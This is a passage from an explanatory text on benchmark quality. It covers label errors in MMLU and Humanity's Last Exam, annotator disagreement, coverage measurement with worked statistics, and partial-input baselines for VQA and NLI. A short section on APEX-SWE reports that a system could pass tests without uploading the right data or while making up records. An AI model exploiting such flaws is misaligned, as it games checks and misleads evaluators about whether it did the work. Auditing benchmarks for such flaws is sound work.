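The audit of MMLU also reports large changes in rank once the bad questions were removed. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to 1st. But only 43 sound virology questions remained, and first and fifth place (93% and 91%) were one question apart. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score supposedly fell from 91% to 43%. Removing bad questions could not cause that drop unless about 84% of the questions were bad, so a fault in one of the test runs seems more likely. The audit is good evidence that MMLU contains many errors, but weak evidence that they change which model is best.

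Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, a rule that tends to collect errors. As an invented example, suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong stored answer, and the models can solve 85% of the rest. The filter keeps about 146 of the 970 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 30 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer doesn't match the stored one. The share of questions with errors rises from 3% to 17%. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also traces HLE's errors to this rule.

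Expert review did not remove all the wrong answers from Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching AI agent and outside experts. Ríos reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

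The organisers' own estimate is lower. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the interval around that figure is about 11% to 21%. If the disputed answers are all wrong, a perfect system would score about 85%. The organisers expect models to reach a "noise ceiling" and have announced a regularly corrected version, HLE-Rolling.

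In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the organisers found 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between their figures and FutureHouse's therefore comes from how much evidence a reviewer needs before rejecting an answer. The organisers argue that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that confirms an answer, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and do not appear in the literature. That is a fair reason not to call those answers wrong, but it means outsiders cannot verify them.

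*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of HLE's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. The sample was limited to text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for HLE's other physics questions.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It combined expert review with repeated attempts by several models, and it passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. More than 668 questions had correct answers before the repairs, since some of the repaired ones had a fault only in the written explanation, which does not affect scores.

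On the repaired benchmark, seven leading models of the time scored 8 to 12 points higher, and their ranking stayed the same. On just the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The size of the gains is a little uncertain because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find doubtful questions, so they were probably more likely to catch a wrong answer in the benchmark when the models disagreed with it.

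### When competent people disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because the task allows more than one reasonable answer. Schlangen calls such disagreement faultless and cites an experiment in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019). They took about 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first.

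If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. After removing unreliable raters, the researchers fitted one statistical model with a single peak and another that allowed several, then tested both on ratings they had held back. The model that allowed several peaks generally predicted those ratings at least as well. Most pairs had one peak, but in 20% of pairs a second peak carried more than a fifth of the weight. For example, people disagreed over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Averaging the two groups would give a rating that few people chose.

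In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary, partly because longer texts demand more attention and may produce more careless answers.

They had also deliberately kept their instructions short. Stricter guidelines would probably have removed some of the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a long-running dispute over whether inference should follow precise rules or capture what ordinary readers conclude. Dataset builders who adopt precise rules get more consistent labels, but for a somewhat different task.

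The right response to disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. Training or extra annotators can deal with carelessness, and builders can fill a gap in the guidelines, for instance by saying whether a conclusion that is only likely counts as entailed. Discussion helps when one annotator has missed a possibility. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), a study of sentences whose readers must supply a missing action, suggests that annotators could reach a consensus by describing the situations they had imagined.

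If a sentence is still ambiguous, the builders can add the missing information. Some of MMLU's law questions depend on American law but don't mention it, which a few extra words would fix. The builders can also accept several answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend collecting enough ratings to score a model on how well it predicts the whole spread of human answers. Collecting those ratings costs far more than collecting a single label per example, and the models of 2019 predicted the spread badly. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes that systems should also detect which sentence pairs are ambiguous.

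### How verification can make a dataset narrower

The easiest response to disagreement among annotators is to drop every example they disagree on. Suppose a team has 1,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The answer depends on the literal meaning of the words in 700 of them, as with "three dogs are on the pavement" and "there is more than one dog". It depends on what the speaker probably meant in the other 300, as with "some students came" and "not all of them came". Annotators disagree on 5% of the literal pairs and 60% of the implied ones, so the team drops 35 literal pairs and 180 implied ones. The dropped pairs include 35 of the 40 that had a wrong label.

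| | All pairs | After dropping disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | 700 (70%) | 665 (85%) |
| Implied meaning | 300 (30%) | 120 (15%) |
| Wrong labels | 40 (4%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Score of a system that gets 95% of literal and 60% of implied pairs right | 84.5% | 89.6% |

The labels are much more accurate, but the share of implied pairs has halved. If the task description calls for 30% implied pairs, the dataset now represents the task less well. The score has risen by 5 points although the system is the same. In practice the rise would probably be larger, because the 120 remaining implied pairs have the most obvious meanings.

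Audits have to decide whether to keep ambiguous examples. Northcutt and colleagues set aside 1,488 of the 2,916 ImageNet pictures with label problems because workers had not agreed on a single right label. Their corrected scores therefore leave out, for example, pictures that show two labelled objects. OpenAI's annotators also screened out software repair problems with vague descriptions when they made SWE-bench Verified.

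In HLE, the undecided questions are concentrated in certain subjects. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues judged more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and biology to be valid, but only 22% to 30% in physics, engineering, the humanities and the "other" category. Most of the remaining statements in those four groups were undecided. Dropping the 689 undecided questions would therefore increase mathematics' share of the benchmark, which is already 41%.

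Zhai and colleagues kept the undecided questions as a separate, labelled group, but other researchers can still use only the clean ones. The HLE result in *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on how AI agents allocate computation while answering, comes from the first 100 of the 668 questions that passed unchanged. These 100 questions are 4% of the benchmark, and none of them needed repair or caused lasting disagreement.

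Builders can limit the damage by counting the examples of each kind before and after removing any, then adding replacements for the kinds that shrank. Scale Labs, which helped make HLE, reports replacing some of the questions removed from the exam with others from a backup pool. Replacements restore the original mix only if they come from the same subjects and are as open to interpretation as the questions they replace.

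## Measuring how much of the task the examples cover

After checking its examples one by one, a team can compare them as a group with the target distribution, which it took from usage logs, official statistics, a theory or expert judgement when it wrote the scope. The team labels every example on each facet, compares the share of examples in each category with the target share, looks for kinds of instance that have no examples, and recomputes the score with the target shares as weights.

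### Labelling the examples and comparing the shares

A language model can do most of the labelling in a large dataset, but people should check the small categories, because labelling errors distort small counts the most. If a dataset of 1,000 images contains no night scenes and the model wrongly labels 1% of the images as night scenes, the tally will show ten night scenes when there are none.

Here is an invented image description dataset of 1,000 images, labelled on one facet, with one model's accuracy on each kind of image:

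| Subject | Target share | Dataset share | Images | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 100 | 60% |
| Streets | 25% | 5% | 50 | 70% |
| Indoor objects | 20% | 5% | 50 | 65% |
| Animals | 15% | 80% | 800 | 95% |

The total variation distance puts the mismatch into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the dataset shares p and the target shares q:

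½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.65) = 0.65

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the dataset and the target have no category in common. It is also the fraction of the dataset the team would have to replace to match the target. Here, they would have to swap 650 animal pictures for pictures of other things.

Another summary is the effective number of categories, which is one over the sum of the squared shares. For the dataset it is 1 / (0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.80²) ≈ 1.5, so the images are about as varied as if they were split evenly between one and a half subjects. For the target it is about 3.5. The effective number is useful as a quick warning before anyone has agreed on a target, but it ignores which categories are large. A dataset with 15% people, 20% streets, 25% indoor objects and 40% animals would also have an effective number of 3.5, although its distance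 from the target is 0.30.

Both numbers depend on how finely the team divides the facet. If all 800 animals are giraffes, and the target of 15% animals breaks down into 0.5% giraffes and 14.5% other animals, splitting the category raises the distance from 0.65 to about 0.80. Dividing categories further never lowers the distance, and putting every image in a single category, "photographs", makes it 0.

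Measuring the distance one facet at a time also misses differences in how the facets combine. If the target has equal shares of sharp indoor, blurred indoor, sharp outdoor and blurred outdoor pictures, a dataset that is half blurred indoor pictures and half sharp outdoor pictures has a distance of 0 on each facet but 0.5 over the four combinations.

### Recomputing the score

The model's raw score on the 1,000 images is its average accuracy weighted by the dataset shares:

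0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.05 × 65 + 0.80 × 95 = 88.75%

Weighting the same accuracies by the target shares gives an estimate of its score on the task:

0.40 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.20 × 65 + 0.15 × 95 = 68.75%

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and pollsters use it when, for example, too few young people answer the phone. The 20-point drop can change which model looks better. A second model that describes 80% of images acceptably in every category scores 80% under either set of weights, so it loses to the first model on the raw score but beats it on the reweighted score.

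A skewed dataset distorts a score only if the model does better on some categories than on others. The gap between the raw and reweighted scores can't exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the model's scores on its best and worst categories. In the example, that limit is 0.65 × 35 = 22.75 points, and the actual gap is close to it.

Reweighting costs precision. The raw score has a standard error of about 1.0 point, treating the images as a random sample. The variance of the reweighted score, in the standard formula that Hait (2026) gives in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, is

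Σ qⱼ² σⱼ² / nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of examples in category j and σⱼ² is the variance of the scores within it, which is aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) for right-or-wrong scoring with accuracy aⱼ. For the example it gives a standard error of about 2.9 points. The reason is that 100 pictures of people now carry 40% of the weight. The 1,000 images are about as informative as 270 drawn in the right proportions, by a calculation known as Kish's effective sample size.

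The 95% interval is about 63% to 74% for the reweighted score and about 87% to 91% for the raw score. The raw interval is much narrower, but it is for a mix of images that doesn't match the task.

The team can also use the formula to decide which images are worth collecting. Pictures of people contribute 46% of the variance, streets 32%, indoor objects 22% and animals about 0.2%. Deleting 700 of the 800 animal pictures would raise the standard error by only about 0.02 points, while adding 100 pictures to each of the other three categories would lower it to about 1.8 points.

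A team that hasn't collected data yet can avoid most of this loss. Hait recommends sampling from the target distribution from the start when it is known, and reserving effective sample sizes for diagnosing existing data. With 1,000 images in the target proportions, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Neyman allocation, the classical optimum, makes each category's sample proportional to qⱼσⱼ, here about 447 people, 261 streets, 217 indoor objects and 75 animals. It also gives 1.4 points, so estimating the σⱼ in advance would hardly be worth the effort.

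Sampling in proportion to the target is best for one fixed target. Keeping every category large enough for users with other targets to reweight makes the overall estimate less precise. Hait considers evaluations in which testers watch the results as they arrive. With J equally important categories, adding up separate guaranteed intervals for each category gives an overall interval at least √J times as wide as one from a single pooled sample, or at least twice as wide for four categories.

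*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses reweighting to correct a possible skew in question difficulty. The researchers rewrote benchmark prompts in a range of writing styles, but some prompts produced no acceptable rewrite, and success depended on how hard the question was, so the surviving set could contain too many easy questions. They measured each question's difficulty as the average performance of all the models they tested, grouped the questions by difficulty, and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. This restores the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, but if that mix does not match the task's, the reweighted set will not either.

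Reweighting also can't correct for unrepresentative examples within a category. It assumes that the examples in each category are a fair sample of that category, and 800 pictures of giraffes are not a fair sample of animal pictures. Suppose the model describes 95% of giraffes acceptably but only 50% of other animals. Its accuracy on animals is then about 51%, and its score on the task is about 62%, not 68.75%. Finding this error would require new pictures of other animals.

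### When a category is empty

If a category has no examples, there is no accuracy to reweight. The team can still bound the score, because accuracy on the missing category must lie between 0% and 100%:

Σ qⱼaⱼ over filled categories ≤ task score ≤ the same sum + Σ qⱼ over empty categories

The width of the range equals the target share of the categories with no examples. If the example dataset had no indoor objects, the score would lie between 55.75% and 75.75%. If it contained only animals, the score would lie between about 14% (0.15 × 95%) and about 99% (14% + 85%). So a score of 95% on animal pictures is compatible with nearly any score on image description.

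People usually narrow such a range by assuming, for instance, that the model does about as well on kitchens as on streets. The assumption may be reasonable, but it should be reported beside the score because in this case it contributes more to the result than the data does.

### What a missing kind shows in a random sample

To use the bounds above, the team needs to know how common the missing kind of item is. A random sample can put an upper limit on this. If n independent random draws from a pool include no items of a kind, that kind's share of the pool is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because a kind with a share of 3/n would be missed only about 5% of the time. For example, if 500 random items include none of a kind, its share is below about 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same bound applies when an audit finds no errors.

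The rule applies only to the pool that the items came from, which may not resemble the task. Suppose a team draws 500 random photographs from a photo-sharing site, finds no medicine labels, and concludes that they make up less than 0.6% of the site's photographs. People rarely post pictures of medicine labels, but a blind person may want them read out every day. If such a photograph is 20 times less likely than others to reach the site, medicine labels could still account for up to about 11% of the photographs that people want described. For a convenience sample, nobody knows this factor, so the rule gives no bound on the task.

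The rule also fails when items are drawn in clumps. If the 500 photographs come from 25 people who each supplied 20, and each person always photographs the same sort of thing, the sample behaves more like 25 independent draws than 500. The bound then rises to about 11% again, this time of the pool itself.

Even a perfectly random sample can miss most of a task with many rare kinds of request, because the rule limits the share of each missing kind, not their combined share. If a task has 1,000 equally common kinds, each has a share of 0.1%. A random sample of 500 then misses any given kind 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and the kinds it misses add up to about 61% of the task. The Good–Turing method estimates the total share of unseen kinds by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size. In this case about 303 kinds would appear once, and 303/500 is 61%. If almost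 every kind appears many times, little of the pool is missing.

### Asking a panel of experts

All this counting relies on a list of categories, and experts can help judge whether the list and the examples make sense. The best-known way to turn their opinions into a number is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for employment tests. Each expert on a panel rates every test item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary" to the job. As Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* sets out, the ratio for an item is

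CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts who rated the item and nₑ is the number who called it essential. It runs from −1, when nobody does, to +1, when everybody does, and it is 0 when exactly half do.

If eight of ten experts call an item essential, its ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. If all ten decided by coin toss, eight or more would call the item essential about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Lawshe's table of minimum values requires 0.62 for a panel of ten, so at least nine experts must call the item essential. The table has an odd value for panels of eight, and later researchers could not establish where it came from. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) re-examined how the table's values were calculated.

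The ratio suits an exam in which each question tests a separate piece of knowledge. It fits image description poorly, because no single photograph is essential. A panel could more usefully rate the kinds of image the task covers, such as blurred photographs or medicine labels. The ratio also ignores the difference between the two lower ratings. If eight of ten experts call an item essential, it gets 0.6 whether the other two call it useful or unnecessary.

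A more serious weakness, which Statistics By Jim points out, is that the ratio can separate necessary questions from unnecessary ones but cannot identify missing facets. If a driving theory test had 20 questions, all about road signs, every expert might call every question essential. Each item would then score a perfect 1.0, as would the content validity index, which is the average over the items, even though the test has no questions about stopping distances. People find it much easier to judge a question in front of them than to notice a missing one. The exercise can easily become a check of what Bean and colleagues call face validity, which is whether a test looks valid at first sight.

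To reduce this problem, a team can ask the experts to list the parts of the task before they see any examples, then have different people match the examples to the list. A part with no matching example is a gap that a vote on the examples would not have revealed.

### Searching existing benchmarks for a use

Someone choosing a model for a particular job instead needs to know whether any existing benchmark contains examples of similar work. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding them. The user types a description of a use, such as "organic chemistry", and the tool searches about 70,000 examples from roughly 20 benchmark suites.

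The search has three stages and takes about five seconds. First, a language model rewrites the description, because a bare phrase looks little like a benchmark question. The best-performing version rewrites it as three short invented test questions in different formats. Next, the tool turns these questions and the stored examples into vectors (lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings) and fetches the nearest examples. Finally, a model removes the ones that are clearly off-topic.

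To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues had a language model propose 20 broad capabilities and six variants of each that differ on one facet, which makes 120 use-cases. For each one they recorded the share of retrieved examples that the judge, GPT-5 mini, labelled "Relevant". Some of the spreads were large:

| Capability | Facet that varies | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Programming language | Python, 0.867 | Go, 0.100 |
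| Debugging | Type of error | Syntax error, 0.867 | Memory leak, 0.269 |
| Translation | Target language | Chinese, 0.600 | Arabic, 0.276 |
| Writing a story | Genre | Fantasy, 0.759 | Historical fiction, 0.517 |

The tool fetches a short list of the closest examples, and Python's 0.867 is the fraction of that list that the judge accepted, not the fraction of all programming examples that use Python. The reported shares fit lists of at most about 30 items, so Python and Go probably correspond to 26 and 3 accepted examples out of 30. A language with 30 good examples in the database would get the same figure as one with 3,000. A very low share is therefore decent evidence of a gap, but a high share doesn't measure how much material there is.

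The order of the other programming languages is also strange. C++ gets 0.741, yet the only dedicated coding benchmark in the database is HumanEval, whose problems are in Python. The judge was instructed to consider whether the skills needed for an example would carry over to the user's task, so it may have counted Python problems as evidence about C++. But the same reasoning seems to apply to Java, which gets 0.286.

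To check whether their search method had caused the spreads, Diddee and colleagues ran a plain keyword search, which returned an example only if it named the variant. They found the same general pattern. But the tool can only find gaps in the suites it indexes, so a benchmark outside them may cover Go well.

People did not agree much about relevance either. Ten language-processing practitioners made 4,260 judgements of the examples retrieved for 71 use-cases, with three people judging each example. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.10 and 0.29 depending on the kind of use-case. Some of this is because kappa tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one category. For academic topics, people rated almost all the examples relevant. But for new use-cases that practitioners had suggested, where the average relevance was 0.70, kappa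 was still only 0.13. For example, one annotator thought that a question about finding an antiderivative was relevant to learning differential equations because solving them requires that skill, while another thought it was not because the question contained no differential equation.

Diddee and colleagues found that most disagreements were between "Relevant" and "Partially Relevant", and they reasonably describe these as differences in strictness. However, their coverage figures count only the examples labelled "Relevant", so they depend on a line that people drew in different places. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labelled about 49% of examples "Relevant", while GPT-5 mini labelled 57%. The practitioners did not check the facets in the 120 use-cases, and the researchers offer these results as pointers for inspection. With a stricter judge, the difference between Python and Go would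 probably remain, but the difference between romance (0.625) and horror (0.583) might disappear.

### When examples on the same subject rank models differently

The same researchers also tested whether examples on the right subject lead to the same conclusions about models as a dedicated test set. They took use-cases that already had such a set, such as answering questions about the Hindu religion, and ran eight fairly small models on both the dedicated set and the examples BenchBrowser retrieved. They kept only use-cases whose retrieved examples people had judged at least partially relevant on average.

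They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, so if 21 pairs agree and 7 are reversed, τ is (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.5. Because small sets of examples give unstable rankings, the researchers also calculated a baseline τ between the ranking from the whole dedicated set and the ranking from a random subset of it about the size of the retrieved set. Rank divergence is this baseline τ minus the τ for the retrieved examples.

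Divergence was small for some use-cases and large for others, and a few rankings reversed. Models at the top of the multiple-choice Hindu Knowledge test could fall almost to the bottom on retrieved examples from HellaSwag, where models pick the most likely continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to changes in format or scoring, differences in how benchmarks define a skill (a logic question about coloured objects and a request for help with a crossword both count as "solving puzzles"), and the difference between recalling something and applying it.

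Part of the divergence may come from the experiment's design. The appendix describes choosing, for each model, the use-case wording whose retrieved examples gave that model its highest score, so two models may have answered different questions. The explanations are still plausible, and they matter for coverage because a facet table that lists only subjects would count the Hindu Knowledge questions and the HellaSwag examples as the same kind of instance. If model rankings change with the format, the table also needs a row for format.

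### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

Comparing the coverage of many benchmarks requires a list of categories that none of their builders wrote. Several research teams have used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the activities they involve. Wang and colleagues, who found that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing compared with the labour market, also measured how many categories the benchmarks cover. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks. GPT-5 then assigned each task to one or more categories in two classifications, one with 23 job families, such as management, and one with 41 work activities, such as getting information. They define coverage as the share of a classification's categories that have at least one task assigned to them.

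| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Work activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

The number of tasks has little to do with coverage. GDPval's 220 tasks reach far more categories than WebShop's 12,251. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities. GDPval alone covers 11 of the job families (47.8%), so the other 42 benchmarks add only two.

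Every benchmark's coverage figure for job families is a multiple of 1/23, so one task anywhere in a family seems to count as covering all of it. The 23 families contain 743 occupations that involve some computer use, an average of about 32 per family, which suggests that "covered" is a generous label.

Labelling mistakes tend to raise such a coverage figure. In a manual check, people agreed with GPT-5's assignments about nine times in ten (the main text and the appendix give different numbers of examples and annotators for this check). That is accurate enough to estimate how common a large category is, but a single wrong label can make an empty category count as covered. With 10,288 tasks, even a 1% error rate would produce about a hundred wrong labels.

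Coverage also doesn't measure proportions. The 43 benchmarks reach 85.4% of work activities, but they concentrate heavily on two, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". These account for 3.1% and 2.4% of American work when Wang and colleagues weight employment by how important each activity is to each occupation. A total variation distance would measure this imbalance.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, used the same 41 activities and got a much lower figure, 59%. He wanted to choose models for banking work from published scores, so he assigned 452 public benchmarks to the activities, and found benchmarks for only 24 of them. The 17 activities without benchmarks were physical and managerial, including operating vehicles, coaching, staffing and negotiating. More than 300 benchmarks counted towards "Processing Information".

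One study found 35 activities on the same list covered, and the other found 24. Most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks and included two robotics benchmarks and Sotopia, which simulates social interactions between people. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by what each one mainly tests, and used a catalogue of language model results. Neither figure is wrong, but a coverage percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule.

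### What a covered category can still lack

A covered category may contain very few examples. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built BusinessCaseBench from 615 questions about 238 business school cases and mapped the questions to O\*NET. The questions cover 55 activities at O\*NET's intermediate level of detail, but 26 of those have only one or two questions, while one has 117. "Explain financial information" has three questions and an average score of 100%. If those questions were pass-or-fail, three passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Patel and colleagues call the mapping "indicative rather than definitive" and leave activities with fewer than three questions out of their chart.

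An area of work can also have plenty of benchmarks but few published scores. Hudson counts the benchmarks for each area of banking separately from the models with scores on them. He finds notably little evidence where the work depends on specialist tests, such as those for regulation and compliance.

Sometimes the label itself is doubtful. Hudson's mapping counts MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as evidence about "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People". Knowing the right answers about psychology or marketing may be relevant to that activity, but it isn't enough to show that a model can judge wine or job applicants. Tasks that look identical can also belong to different activities. Hua and colleagues give the example of compiling a table of numbers from a set of reports, which could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, so whoever labels the task needs to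 know who wants the table and why.

Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between relevance and representativeness. Classifying a task as legal work shows that it is relevant to lawyers, but it may still be a simplified version that leaves out the context and most of the steps. They found that 27.0% of the tasks required only one work activity, whereas most jobs mix several. BusinessCaseBench has a similar limit, which its makers acknowledge. Each question gives the model a complete written case and takes a single answer, so the model never has to ask a client for missing information or negotiate with anyone.

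Finally, a task may be labelled with an activity that its scoring doesn't check. Hua and colleagues audited all 25 public tasks of one type in APEX-SWE, the software benchmark in which a script could pass one task without uploading the right list of users. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a system could alter content from the source data and still pass every test. Hua and colleagues list record-keeping among the activities in the user-list task, so a tally would count the task towards record-keeping, even though a system that made up the records could get full marks.

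## Testing whether the examples can be solved without doing the task

Even when a dataset has correct answers and wide coverage, a system can score well without doing the task if something in the examples reveals the answers. Builders look for such shortcuts with a partial-input baseline. They remove information that the task should require, such as the photograph in a question about a photograph, and measure how well a model does with what is left.

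Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe the standard procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). Builders cut every example down to a chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. Many recent benchmarks have no training set, so researchers now often prompt an existing model with the reduced examples instead.

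Schlangen gives another giraffe example, a dataset of yes/no questions about images. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, and the correct answer is yes for all 500 that mention giraffes and no for the other 500. Reviewers would find no wrong answers, but a model that is never given the images could score 100% by answering yes only when the question contains the word "giraffe".

The builders can repair this by finding, for each question, a similar image that makes the opposite answer right, which brings the dataset to 2,000 items. A model without the images gets the same input for both items in a pair, so any fixed rule it follows gets one of them right and scores 50%. If the builders give credit only when both items in a pair are right, it scores 0%, while tossing a coin for every item would score about 25%. A model that understands the images can still get everything right.

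### Questions about photographs

Real datasets have weaker versions of the giraffe pattern. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. It asked workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that required the image to answer. Even so, a model given only the question scored 50.39%, while the same kind of model given the image as well scored 57.75%. On yes/no questions the gap was about 2 points (78.41% against 80.50%).

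People scored 83.30% with the image and 40.81% without it, so the image raised their score by 42 points, compared with 7 for the model. Without the image, the model beat people by almost 10 points. It had probably learned which answers the workers tended to give. General knowledge can't easily explain its lead, because people also know that bananas are usually yellow. Some of the lead may come only from wording, since the scoring required an exact match with the workers' answers.

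*Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports a similar pattern on DAQUAR, an earlier set of questions about images. A model given only the questions scored 17.15%, close to the 19.43% scored by the best model with images and well above the 7.86% scored by people who guessed.

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, removed the question as well. On Visual7W, where each question has four options, their model scored 67.1% with the image, question and options, 58.5% without the image, and 52.9% with the options alone. Guessing would score 25%, so the options alone gave the model about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Much of what the model learned was specific to the dataset, since the version without images fell from 58.5% to 41.1% on Visual7W when it was trained on the VQA questions instead.

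*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) traced some of the patterns in VQA to how workers wrote the questions. Workers could see the photograph, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there was one. Always answering yes to questions starting "Do you see a" would score 87% on those questions. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those starting "How many".

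To remove these patterns, they built pairs like those in the giraffe example. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, by asking workers to change the scene until the answer flipped. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers the 24 photographs in the collection most similar to the original. The workers picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people answered the question for the new photograph.

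| Model | Old training and test sets | Old training set, balanced test set | Balanced training set of similar size, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% |
| MCB (winner of the 2016 VQA challenge) | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% |

MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to nearly 15, so the image now mattered more. But the question-only model still scored over 41%, because the pairing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, such as one asking for the colour of a banana, workers found no suitable photograph. For about another 9%, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. The scoring also gave partial credit for an answer that only one or two of the ten people had given, so the same answer could score on both photographs.

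### Sentence pairs

Natural language inference has the same problem in text. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the system decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or undecided (neutral). A model given only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always chooses the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

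For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a reason, which made them longer. The instructions probably reinforced these shortcuts. SNLI's sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and its sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment.

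Gururangan and colleagues point out that such patterns make no single example wrong, and that the fault is in the distribution of the sample.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model given only the hypothesis on ten inference datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On SPR, a dataset generated automatically from other annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%). It showed no improvement over guessing on the other four. These were the smallest datasets, with 10,000 examples or fewer, so the model may have had too little data to learn any patterns they contain.

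### The same test on recent benchmarks

Leading models still do well without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six widely used image and video benchmarks with the images and videos removed. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the highest figures in medicine.

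These ratios look worse than they are, because they give models credit for lucky guesses. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark, shows how much this matters. Without the visual evidence, commercial models averaged 51.47%, which was 21.27 points lower than with it. That is 71% of their normal accuracy, much like the results in *Mirage*. But guessing would score 25.92%, and the share of their above-chance accuracy that they kept is

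(51.47 − 25.92) / (72.74 − 25.92) ≈ 55%.

That is still a lot for a benchmark that is meant to test vision.

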